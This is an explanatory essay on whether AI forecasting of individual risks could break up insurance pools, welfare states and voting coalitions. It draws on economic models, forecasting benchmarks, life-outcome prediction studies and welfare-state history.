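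Losses often fall heavily on a few people, as they did in the flood town. Most voters then have a below-average risk, so majority rule does little to protect an insurance pool. *The Market for Creampuffs* (Iversen 2016) models the welfare state and finds that when people can credibly share data about their risk with insurers, they become more polarized over how much insurance the state should provide and who should pay for it. In the model, a majority sometimes favors moving to separate private markets, depending partly on which party governs.

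### When only some people see the forecast

Suppose each member can privately look up her own risk, but the pool cannot check it. Low-risk members still leave, because they get 9.8 on their own and only 9.165 in the pool. But they can't form their own pool, because high-risk people would claim to be low-risk and join it. Private knowledge is therefore worse here than publishing everyone's risk, since the low-risk half get 9.8 instead of 9.84 and the high-risk half get 8.44 either way.

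Adverse selection occurs when people use what they know about their own risk to decide whether to buy insurance, leaving the insurer with worse risks than it allowed for. According to a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2025), the outcome depends on whether people can reliably share this knowledge with the insurer. Pools may separate by risk if they can, but otherwise fees may rise until the scheme collapses.

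Four groups of equal size, with risks of 15, 22, 28 and 35 per cent, show how this happens. At a price of 16, only the 15 per cent group prefers to leave the pool. When it does, the pool's average risk rises and the price has to rise to 18.13. The 22 per cent group would have stayed at 16, but it leaves at the new price, which raises the price again to 20.16. The 28 per cent group stays at that price, so the pool settles at half its original size. Whether a pool like this shrinks further depends on how far apart the remaining risks are and how much its members dislike risk.

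People will look up their risk even if they would all vote against publishing it. In the two-group example, a member who looks while nobody else does can leave if she is low-risk and stay at the old price if she is high-risk, which raises her expected utility from 9.165 to 9.48. If everyone else has looked, her expected utility is 9.12 if she looks too and 9.0 if she doesn't. Each member therefore does better by looking, whatever the others do, but when they all look, each member's expected utility falls from 9.165 to 9.12. A group that agreed to stay ignorant would need some way to stop its members from looking.

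Hirshleifer found a similar gap between private and public value. In his numerical example, a trader who is the only one to learn which state will occur raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If he first bets all his wealth on what he knows and then publishes it, his expected utility rises to 10.88. If everyone learns it at once, expected utility stays at 9.54, because they all own the same things and have nothing to trade. People may therefore spend heavily on forecasts that are worthless to them as a group.

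AI may instead give the advantage to the insurer. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) studies an insurer that can infer statistical patterns its customers can't see. The insurer can use these patterns to set finely tuned prices, but the prices may reveal what it knows.

Suppose a single company can see which customers have a 5 per cent risk and which have a 45 per cent risk, while the customers all think their risk is 25 per cent and would pay up to 19 for cover. The company would like to sell cover to the low-risk half for 19 and turn the others away. But if customers notice that it is turning people away, those it accepts will realize they are low-risk and pay no more than 3.96. If the company charges each informed customer as much as she will pay, it makes 0.76 on a low-risk customer and 3.96 on a high-risk one, or 2.36 on average. If it says nothing and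 charges everyone 19, it makes an average of 3. It therefore keeps everyone in one pool and takes the whole benefit of pooling as profit. A competitor with the same forecast could draw low-risk people out of the pool by offering them cheaper cover. Brunnermeier and his co-authors find a more complicated version of this compromise, in which the insurer does best by hiding its advantage in some cases and disclosing everything in others.

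### When the forecast comes after people have signed

If the members have already made a binding agreement, the low-risk half may regret signing once they see the forecast, but they can leave only if the others let them. Leaving to form their own pool would save each of them 12.8 and cost each high-risk member 12.8, so no payment could make both sides better off. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) gives the general result, which goes back to Milgrom and Stokey (1982). If people start with the same beliefs and revise them in the standard Bayesian way, they won't all agree to trade away from an arrangement that was already efficient, whatever news they receive.

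The result depends on people interpreting the news in the same way. *Inertial Updating with General Information* describes two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have 5 units of a good in all three possible states, so neither faces any risk. They then receive public information with no single obvious interpretation, and they draw different conclusions from it. Alice agrees to a trade that gives her 5.30 units in the second state and 4.81 in each of the other two, and Bob takes the other side. Each expects to gain, although both have given up full insurance to bet against each other. An ambiguous forecast might therefore lead people to abandon, by mutual consent, an agreement they would have kept after a clear one.

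In a pool, the timing of a forecast matters only while members are bound to stay. If they renew each year, a forecast of next year's losses arrives before they sign again, and the low-risk half can leave.

### A reform that uncertainty blocks

Ignorance can also prevent an agreement. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would make a country richer, and used free trade as their main example. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 40 work in an industry that will benefit from lower tariffs. They know that they will each gain 0.2. The other 60 work in an industry that will shrink. Twenty of them will move to the growing industry and gain 0.2, and 40 will lose 0.2, but none of them knows which group she will be in. Each of the 60 therefore expects

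$$\frac{20 \times 0.2 - 40 \times 0.2}{60} \approx -0.067$$

and votes against the reform. It fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it and total gains exceed total losses. The voters don't need to dislike risk for this to happen, and they can all know that a majority would be glad of the reform afterwards.

The same thing can happen when the gains are far larger than the losses. If 51 voters would gain 5 each and 49 would lose 1 each, but only 49 of the winners know who they are, the other 51 voters (2 winners and 49 losers) each expect to lose about 0.76. They vote down a reform that would bring the group a net gain of 206.

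An accurate forecast would show the hidden winners that they would gain, and the reform would pass. People could also learn this by living under the reform, but only if someone had already introduced it. Fernandez and Rodrik think this explains what happened in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these countries to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. The winners could in principle promise to compensate the losers, but once they knew they were the winners, they would have a majority and a reason to break the promise.

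Fernandez and Rodrik also give an example in which uncertainty helps a reform pass. Seventy voters will lose 0.067 each and 30 will gain 0.3 each, but only ten of the winners know they will gain. The other 90 voters each expect a gain of about 0.015, so everyone votes for the reform, and 70 people later wish they hadn't. A forecast of who would gain and lose would have blocked it. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that uncertainty still favours the status quo over time, because voters can repeal a reform that disappoints them, but if they reject one, they never learn who would have gained.

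Ciccone disputes this bias in *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment on their paper. He shows that in their own model, uncertainty can lead voters to adopt and keep a reform that they would have rejected if they had known their position. Once the reform is in force, some workers pay the cost of moving to the favoured industry. They want to keep the reform because they can't get their money back and now earn more under it.

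Ciccone also points out that if voters know the distribution of gains and losses but not their own place in it, they pass exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed total losses. The reform in the first example would then pass unanimously, because everyone would expect to gain 0.04. So the problem comes from some people knowing their position while others don't.

| Who knows how the reform will affect them | Votes for | Votes against |
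|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 |
| The 40 workers in the growing industry | 40 | 60 |
| Everybody | 60 | 40 |

A forecast that gradually improves could therefore destroy the majority for a reform and later restore it. *Collective Experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2019) examines a policy whose winners learn their position in two stages. If the group votes by majority at each stage, it may abandon the policy halfway, before the remaining winners learn that they would gain.

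### Who decides the vote

When nobody knows her own position, everyone votes according to the average gain, with some allowance for risk. When everybody knows, a majority vote follows the median voter, the person in the middle if they all line up from the biggest loser to the biggest winner. If each person can veto the agreement, the one who gains least decides. Revealing everyone's position at once therefore has these effects under majority rule:

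| Average gain | Median voter's gain | Effect of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Destroys the majority | The flood town's pool |
| Positive | Positive | Spares the majority but ends unanimity if anyone loses | The trade reform with 60 winners |
| Negative | Positive | Creates a majority | A policy from which 60 people gain 1 and 40 lose 2 |

In the last row, the forecast creates a majority for a policy that does more harm than good. Behind the veil, all 100 people would have rejected it because each would have expected to lose 0.2. Once the 60 winners know who they are, they can pass it and leave the other 40 with the losses. If a reform's total gains exceed its total losses and voters don't mind risk, a forecast can create a majority for it only where some people already knew more about their position than others, as the workers in the growing industry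 did.

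## How well AI can predict who gains and who loses

The examples of the flood town's list and the votes on trade reform both assume that somebody can tell people in advance whether they will gain or lose. The argument's second premise is that AI will do this precisely and early enough to matter. Researchers have tested AI forecasting most thoroughly on public events such as elections and oil prices, where the best systems now roughly match the best human forecasters. But agreements like the flood town's pool break up over what will happen to individuals, such as whose house will flood, and the evidence on predicting that is older and less complete.

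### Public events

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a benchmark called ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The benchmark has two kinds of question. Software generates the dataset questions from published series, such as economic statistics and share prices. The market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, which call for more judgment.

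In March 2026 superforecasters still led on both dataset and market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best one, built by the British start-up Cassi, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce an overall gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time.

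The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions two years later. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to this use of the 2024 baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time and has planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

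Another difficulty is that forecasters see the current market price when they answer a market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had improved on that price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price and none beat it convincingly, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore partly reflects a system's ability to recognize when not to change the market price. Nobody trades contracts on whether a particular family will lose its home, so a system that predicts how individual people will fare has no market price to start from.

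The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which the ten best AI bots and ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same new questions. A score of zero means the teams tied, and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
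| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress until mid-2025 and then nearly caught up with the Pros. In spring 2026 they did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers (3.47) and worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02), although Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The Pros won 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the final difference that summer was far too small to show that either team was better. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

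On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. Entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the start-up Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches, though he no longer thinks anyone can dismiss AI forecasters.

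Cup questions resolve within about four months, and those in the spring tournament against the Pros resolved by May. Forecasts this far ahead come early enough to affect next year's insurance premium, but a constitution or a climate treaty lasts much longer.

### Comparing two futures

To decide whether to sign an agreement, a person needs to compare her life with it and her life without it. Conditional questions, such as what will happen if the country adopts the agreement, come closer to this comparison than ordinary forecasting questions do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions in about 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts its author, Scott Alexander, consulted in 2026 thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Cassi disagrees,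 and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an agreement will cause. Towns on dangerous rivers are more likely to set up flood pools, so a good forecaster will give a higher chance of flooding to a town that has one, even if the pool does nothing to cause floods. Alexander suggests having an AI forecast every combination of the other relevant facts, so that it can compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine.

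Nobody can check such a comparison directly, because the country either signs or doesn't, and only one outcome can be observed. Researchers at the institute are therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again. A good score would show only that a system can separate cause from correlation in a game with fixed rules.

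The low price of AI forecasts may matter to this argument as much as their accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At the higher price, a government might commission a forecast of a treaty's overall effects, but hardly anyone would pay for one about a single household.

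### Taxes and benefits

For some policies, households can already get an excellent forecast of who would gain and who would lose, even without AI. Economists use microsimulation models such as EUROMOD, which covers the European Union. The model uses records of real households to calculate each one's taxes and benefits under the current and proposed rules, then takes the difference to find how much each household would gain or lose.

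Suppose a government plans a tax of 1 per cent of income to pay for a grant of 500 euros a year per child. A household that earns 40,000 euros and has one child gains 100 euros a year, while a childless household on the same income loses 400. Both can work this out, so there is hardly any veil of ignorance over the first year. The calculation leaves out people who change their working hours or fail to claim the grant, but these errors rarely lead a loser to expect a gain.

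The effects of the same reform are much harder to predict over a lifetime. Suppose a childless man of 25 will earn an average of 40,000 euros a year for forty years, so the reform will cost him 16,000 euros in tax. If he later has two children and draws the grant for eighteen years for each, he receives 18,000 euros and comes out 2,000 ahead. If he has one child, he ends up 7,000 behind. To tell him whether he should vote for a permanent version of the reform, someone would have to predict how many children he will have.

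### How a person's life will go

The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They had data on 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000, including almost 13,000 variables from interviews between the child's birth and ninth birthday. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the main carer had been laid off.

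The measure of accuracy was $R^2$, which is 0 for guessing the average for every family and 1 for always being right. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables did nearly as well as the best machine-learning models.

People often cite these results as proof that nobody can predict lives. But a forecast can be very poor at naming victims and still sort people well enough to break up a risk pool. Suppose that a misfortune strikes a share $p$ of people, and that a well-calibrated forecast divides them into two equal groups with risks of $p+d$ and $p-d$. Its $R^2$ is then $d^2/[p(1-p)]$, so

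$$d = \sqrt{R^2\,p(1-p)}$$

For an average risk of 25 per cent, an $R^2$ of 0.05 corresponds to two halves with risks of about 15 and 35 per cent, and an $R^2$ of 0.2 to halves at about 6 and 44 per cent. These are close to two of the splits in the earlier insurance model, where the low-risk half preferred to leave the pool. So the scores that made the Challenge famous as a failure would have been high enough to end that agreement if members were free to leave and had no other reason to stay. Since four variables predicted nearly as well as 13,000, most of that danger existed before modern AI.

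A later model, life2vec, had much richer data. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained it on Danish registers of people's health, education, work and income. They represented each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model represents a text as a sequence of words. In a sample of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within four years, the model correctly classified about 78 per cent as having died or survived.

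In the general population, far fewer than half of people that age die within four years. Suppose that 2 per cent do and that the model is right 78 per cent of the time about both those who die and those who live. Out of 10,000 people, it would flag 156 of the 200 who will die, along with 2,156 who will live. Someone it flagged would have a 6.7 per cent chance of dying, compared with 0.6 per cent for someone it didn't. Most of the people flagged would live, but a life insurer could hardly ignore a risk nearly twelve times as high.

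Researchers only partly understand why individual lives are so hard to predict. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed members of 40 families from the American study. They distinguished between errors that better data and methods could remove and errors caused by events that happen after the data are collected. AI can reduce the first kind of error but can do little about the second, which might come from a car accident in the fifth year of a six-year forecast.

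### How people will respond

A policy's effects also depend on how people respond to it, and language models can predict some responses well. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted how each version of a message or question would change people's answers, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. They were just as accurate for studies that were still unpublished when the model was trained, so the accuracy didn't simply come from results in its training data. However, GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

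These were mostly effects on average opinion. To predict individuals' answers, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a standard social survey as each of them would. The model reproduced participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

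Newer models may well do better at both tasks. But a system that predicts how a woman will answer a question about unemployment benefit has not predicted whether she'll need it. Such systems seem more useful to a politician who wants to know which voters will abandon an agreement than to the voters, at least until someone tests whether they can predict changes in people's income or health.

### Which jobs AI will affect

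Economists have been trying to predict which workers will lose from automation since before chatbots existed. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2017) estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne first circulated that figure in 2013, and total employment has grown since. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) more modestly estimated which occupations were "exposed" to language models, meaning that human raters and GPT-4 often judged that a model could halve the time a task in the occupation takes.

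Knowing that a worker is exposed to AI isn't enough to predict whether she will gain or lose. If software halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract, she may earn more, or her firm may hire fewer lawyers. Employment data support this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed American occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others. Older workers in exposed jobs were little affected. Wages in those jobs rose, which would make sense if firms were keeping fewer but more experienced people. An index with one number per occupation would have given younger and older workers the same forecast.

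Even the cause of the decline is disputed. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations in the United States had hardly changed. So the exposure measures seem to have identified a group that did worse than others, but they don't show whether AI was responsible or who would be next.

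### What experts expect for the economy

Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public how AI will affect the American economy. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of about 2.5 per cent, somewhat above official projections. The average economist gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, yet the economists' forecasts for the economy differed little from one another or from past trends.

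They also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists expected growth of about 3.5 per cent in this scenario. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and the wealthiest tenth of households to hold 80 per cent of all wealth. Experts attributed roughly half of the fall in the labour force, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The forecasts varied more in this scenario. The experts disagreed about the long run mostly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected such AI at different times.

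The published models differ just as much. Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth in the near term, while Korinek has modelled an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18 per cent a year and wages collapse unless the government redistributes. A worker who believed Korinek's model would want a very different tax system from a worker who believed Acemoglu's estimate.

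Even if everyone agreed that 10 million jobs would be lost, nobody would know whose. Similarly, the wealth forecast predicts how much the richest tenth will own in 2050, but not which families will be in that tenth. It could make people more eager to pool their risks, since they would learn that there is more to insure against.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a flood forecast, a forecast about people may change the behavior it predicts. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. If every medical student had believed him and avoided radiology, the shortage would have raised the pay of existing radiologists.

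A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to the forecast. Suppose that 30 per cent of new paralegals would fail to find work if nobody published a forecast, and that every percentage point in a published forecast $F$ puts off enough students to lower the failure rate by half a point. The rate will then be $30 - 0.5F$. If the forecaster publishes 30, the rate will be 15, but a forecast of 20 will be correct. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani showed in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast exists as long as people's reactions are continuous.

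One person's reaction often isn't. If a forecaster tells Anna that she will lose her job, she may retrain and avoid it, and if he tells her that she's safe, she may stay put and lose it. Neither announcement can come true. An accurate forecast about a group therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can publish an accurate list of its members, even with perfect data. (A forecaster who keeps quiet about Anna can still be right about her, which favours an insurer or employer over Anna.)

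### Who makes the forecasts

Many of the people making claims about AI forecasting have a commercial interest in the subject. Preseen, Cassi and FutureSearch sell AI forecasts, and Good Judgment sells human ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent within five years. These interests don't make any of them wrong. One of Preseen's developers turned 35 dollars into 1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That result is harder to fake than a claim in a press release, but traders who lost similar stakes don't get news coverage.

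Tournaments on future questions prevent information about the outcome from leaking into the test. Several papers have claimed that language models beat superforecasters after testing them on past events. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusts these claims because such leaks are possible. A leak could also make a model that predicts past evictions or illnesses look more accurate than it is.

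Negotiators also have a motive to skew forecasts. A government that can show it would lose from a draft treaty can justify asking for a larger transfer, so it has an incentive to commission a model that predicts a loss. If each party brings its own model, better technology may produce more forecasts without helping them agree on one.

Access to AI forecasts is also unequal. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the start-up Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. Another start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government and warns a large American company about likely regulations. So the people with the most money at stake may be the first to learn how a rule will affect them, while everyone else still votes without knowing, which is the kind of unequal knowledge that blocked the trade reform.

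### Why the distant future may get harder to see

An essay in the newsletter Forward Pass argues that AI can also thicken the veil. If you walk in a random direction for a day, you will probably end up somewhere much like where you started, but if you fly a plane in a random direction, you can predict very little about tomorrow's surroundings from today's. The more AI changes the world, the less a person can predict from her present job, wealth or nationality where she will end up, and the more she should expect something like an average human life. Professionals who earn a living from their intelligence may find that nobody pays for it any more. In the extreme, people would be in something like Rawls's original position, with a selfish reason to want a society that treats everyone well.

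Forecasting can improve while change speeds up, and a toy model shows how the two combine. Suppose a person's distance from the average shrinks each year to a fraction $\rho$ of its size, while chance adds enough new differences to keep the overall spread the same. People's positions today then account for a share $\rho^{2t}$ of the differences between them $t$ years from now. Let $\rho$ be 0.98 in a slowly changing world and 0.85 in a fast-changing one, and suppose AI could also foresee everything that will happen to people in the next two years.

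| Years ahead | Slow world | Fast world | Fast world with two years' perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 72% | 100% |
| 5 | 82% | 20% | 38% |
| 20 | 45% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

With the AI, people in the fast world know more about next year than people in the slow world do, but far less about the years after the next presidential terms end. Two years of perfect foresight move the whole curve two years to the right. The real numbers could be very different, but the veil of ignorance thins for near events and thickens for distant ones as long as change speeds up more than foresight lengthens.

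Forethought similarly worries that technology might advance so fast that even the best tools leave people unable to follow events, though it thinks AI could also give everyone access to forecasts as good as a superforecaster's. It thinks things could go either way because the quality of people's current reasoning tools affects how well they choose the next ones.

There is some evidence that AI is an unusually hard subject to forecast. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, that year. Some experts reply that these misses are all one correlated mistake, which may not recur. There is little evidence about how accurate even human forecasters are over longer periods. In 2022 the Forecasting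 Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved. The two groups did about equally well. AI forecasters haven't been good for long enough for anyone to score them over several years.

Forward Pass goes too far, however, in inferring that people who are uncertain about their future will expect an average life. A country with the leading AI companies and most of the computer chips may have no idea how rich it will be in 2050 and still expect to be richer than the rest. Forward Pass accepts that many of tomorrow's rich will come from today's rich, but expects enough turnover that today's rich will want some protection.

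Likely winners will accept equal shares only if their bad outcomes are bad enough. Suppose that many countries could pool their gains from AI, which would guarantee each of them 125, and that governments value gains by their square root, as people did in the insurance model. One country has an even chance of gaining 40 or 360 by itself. That gamble is worth as much to it as a sure 160, so it stays out of the pool. If the possible gains were 0 or 400 instead, the average would still be 200, but the gamble would be worth only 100 and the country would join. Faster change therefore helps agreement only if the likely winners believe they could really lose out.

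### Where the premise holds today

How precise and how early a forecast needs to be depends on the agreement.

| What someone wants to know | Within a year or so | Ten years ahead or more |
|---|---|---|
| What a tax change will do to her household | Nearly exact, without AI | Depends on children, work and health |
| Whether illness, eviction or job loss will strike her | Good enough to sort people into groups, not to name the victims | Little evidence |
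| What AI will do to her occupation | Some signs for young workers in exposed jobs | Experts disagree even about the totals |
| What AI will do for her country | No tested forecasts | Ranges too wide to rank most countries |

The premise is strongest for a contract that people renew every year and can leave freely, because even a weak forecast of personal risk can split its members. Ordinary statistics had already created this problem, and AI adds to it mainly by making forecasts cheaper and more detailed. The premise is weakest for a rule meant to last through decades of rapid technological change, since nobody has shown that any person or machine can predict who will gain from such a rule.

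The hard cases are long agreements in which a coarse forecast is enough to suggest who would gain or lose. A government with most of the world's advanced chips doesn't need to know its income in 2050 to suspect that it would do better outside an equal split. Even if that suspicion is wrong, it could keep the government from signing.

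## Social insurance as risks became predictable

Welfare states provide the longest real test of the argument. Most rich democracies built theirs in the first half of the twentieth century, when few people could judge their own chances of falling seriously ill or losing their jobs. Doctors, insurers and lenders have since become much better at predicting these risks. If people agreed to share risks mainly because they didn't know their own, support for sharing should have weakened, especially where people could leave the shared scheme.

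### A danger everyone shared

*Risk-Sharing and Social Justice* (Dryzek and Goodin, 1986) traces the post-war welfare state to the uncertainty of the Second World War. In peacetime, the rich and secure can foresee that they will mostly pay for others. The paper quotes Charles Booth, who campaigned for old-age pensions in Britain and conceded in 1892 that people's chances of poverty were not equal. During the war, bombs fell on the comfortable as well as the poor, so people who had always felt safe had a selfish reason to want everyone protected.

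In 1940–41 the British Parliament debated a scheme to insure property against bombing. Most owners had to join, and the premiums did not reflect each building's risk. George Benson, an MP, asked why an owner in the Lake District, who was practically safe, had to share the burden of an owner in Coventry. Another member called out, "We are all in the war."

The exchange supports the theory less than it seems to. Everyone in the chamber knew that Coventry was more dangerous than the Lake District, so ignorance can't explain why owners in safe areas paid. They paid because the law made them, and perhaps because many people thought it right. The government also wanted to protect financial institutions that relied on property values, and to take money out of circulation during a period of inflation. Dryzek and Goodin reply that a gap in the private insurance market would not explain why the government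 ignored differences in risk when it set the premiums. They think people's motives must have changed.

They also compared countries' scores on an index of wartime uncertainty with their social security spending in 1933 and 1949. The index depended partly on how long a country had been at war or a battlefield. Neutral countries scored zero, Denmark scored very low because Germany occupied it within days, and Britain and Japan scored very high. But a long war also leaves widows, disabled soldiers and ruined houses, and a government may spend more on them even if its citizens' motives haven't changed. Sweden stayed neutral but later built one of the world's most generous welfare states.

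The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had a different explanation. They thought that wars get people used to higher taxes, which governments go on spending in peacetime. They also described an "inspection effect", in which a government takes stock of its population for a war and may discover how badly many people live, which may create a consensus for doing something about it. In that case people would agree because they had learned about other people's lives rather than their own risks.

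Shared danger doesn't always produce lasting agreement. The historian R. H. Tawney wrote that once the crisis of the First World War was over, Britain's wartime economic controls were attacked by the same interests that would have blocked them in peacetime.

### How better data could break up the pool

*Big Data and the Welfare State* (Iversen and Rehm, 2022) also argues that uncertainty helped to create the welfare state, and examines what happens as that uncertainty fades. Its history starts with mutual aid societies, whose members insured one another against misfortunes such as illness. The societies could not reliably tell good risks from bad, and when they tried to cover more people or pay higher benefits, many of their most valued members left. They also could not promise young members that a later generation would pay for them in old age.

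A government could solve both problems by making everyone join. Richer and safer people objected, but the working and middle classes outvoted them. Iversen and Rehm argue that ignorance kept this opposition small, not that everyone once agreed.

Iversen and Rehm (2021), in *The Data Revolution and the Transformation of Social Protection*, give a simple formula for how people judge their own risk. Someone who knows nothing about her own case assumes that she is average, and she moves away from the average as she learns more. Let $\bar p$ be the average risk, $s$ the risk that her own evidence points to, and $\alpha$ the precision of that evidence, from 0 to 1. She then puts her risk at

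$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha)\bar p$$

In the insurance model used earlier, the average risk was 25 per cent, and members preferred to stand alone if they estimated their own risk at below about 20.9 per cent. A member whose evidence points to 5 per cent will therefore want to leave once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.21. Better evidence also makes people's estimates of their own risk diverge, even if nobody's real risk has changed. People whose evidence points to 5 and 45 per cent estimate their risks at 23 and 27 per cent if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but at 15 and 35 per cent if it is 0.5.

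A low-risk person who wants private cover also has to convince an insurer that she is low-risk. A certified laboratory test or a fitness tracker can help her do that. Insurers then assume that anyone who refuses to share such evidence is a higher risk, and charge them more. In the earlier example, four equal groups have risks of 15, 22, 28 and 35 per cent. People at 15 and 22 per cent disclose their risk to avoid paying a price based on the average of 25 per cent. The average among the rest is then 31.5 per cent, so people at 28 per cent disclose too. A privacy law that only lets people withhold their data would not stop this.

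| Who can judge a person's risk | What Iversen and Rehm expect |
|---|---|
| Hardly anybody | Broad support for a public pool |
| The person but not the insurer | Private insurance breaks down, and a majority backs a public pool that low-risk people oppose |
| Both | Private insurance works for those who can afford it, and more people turn against the public pool |

Voters could still keep everyone in a public pool. But in 2009 about half of American health spending went on 5 per cent of the population, which suggests that most people's risk is well below the average. That low-risk majority might vote for a system that charged them less. Even if they don't, a government may start to imitate private insurers by charging patients more for treatment, cutting cover for high-risk groups or letting people buy extras.

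AI could also let an insurer judge a person's risk when she cannot, a case the table leaves out. If the insurer hid what it knew, as it sometimes does in the model by Brunnermeier and his co-authors, voters would learn little about their own risks. They might then keep supporting public insurance, even while private companies sorted them into groups.

### Paying twice

Someone who buys private insurance to replace a public service pays for her own plan and still pays taxes for the service she doesn't use. This double-payment problem keeps many people in public systems they would otherwise leave. It can even raise support for those systems, because rich and healthy people who can't practically leave may demand a better public service, although they would have preferred a private one.

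The problem shrinks as other people leave the public service. Suppose a private health plan costs 6 a year on top of taxes, and people think it is worth only 4 more than the public service, so nobody buys it. People with private plans have less reason to vote for public spending, so suppose also that whenever another tenth of the population leaves, the public service gets worse and the private plan's advantage grows by 1. Once a fifth have left, the plan is worth its price, and if any more leave, everyone who can afford it will follow. The same country could therefore end up with almost everyone in the public service or almost everyone outside it, depending on how many had already left.

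Better data can start the process. Suppose the healthiest quarter of the population can prove their low risk and buy the plan for 3.50. They leave even though nobody else has. The plan is then worth 6.50 to the other three-quarters, which is more than its full price of 6, so they begin to leave too, and most of the people who leave have learned nothing new about their health.

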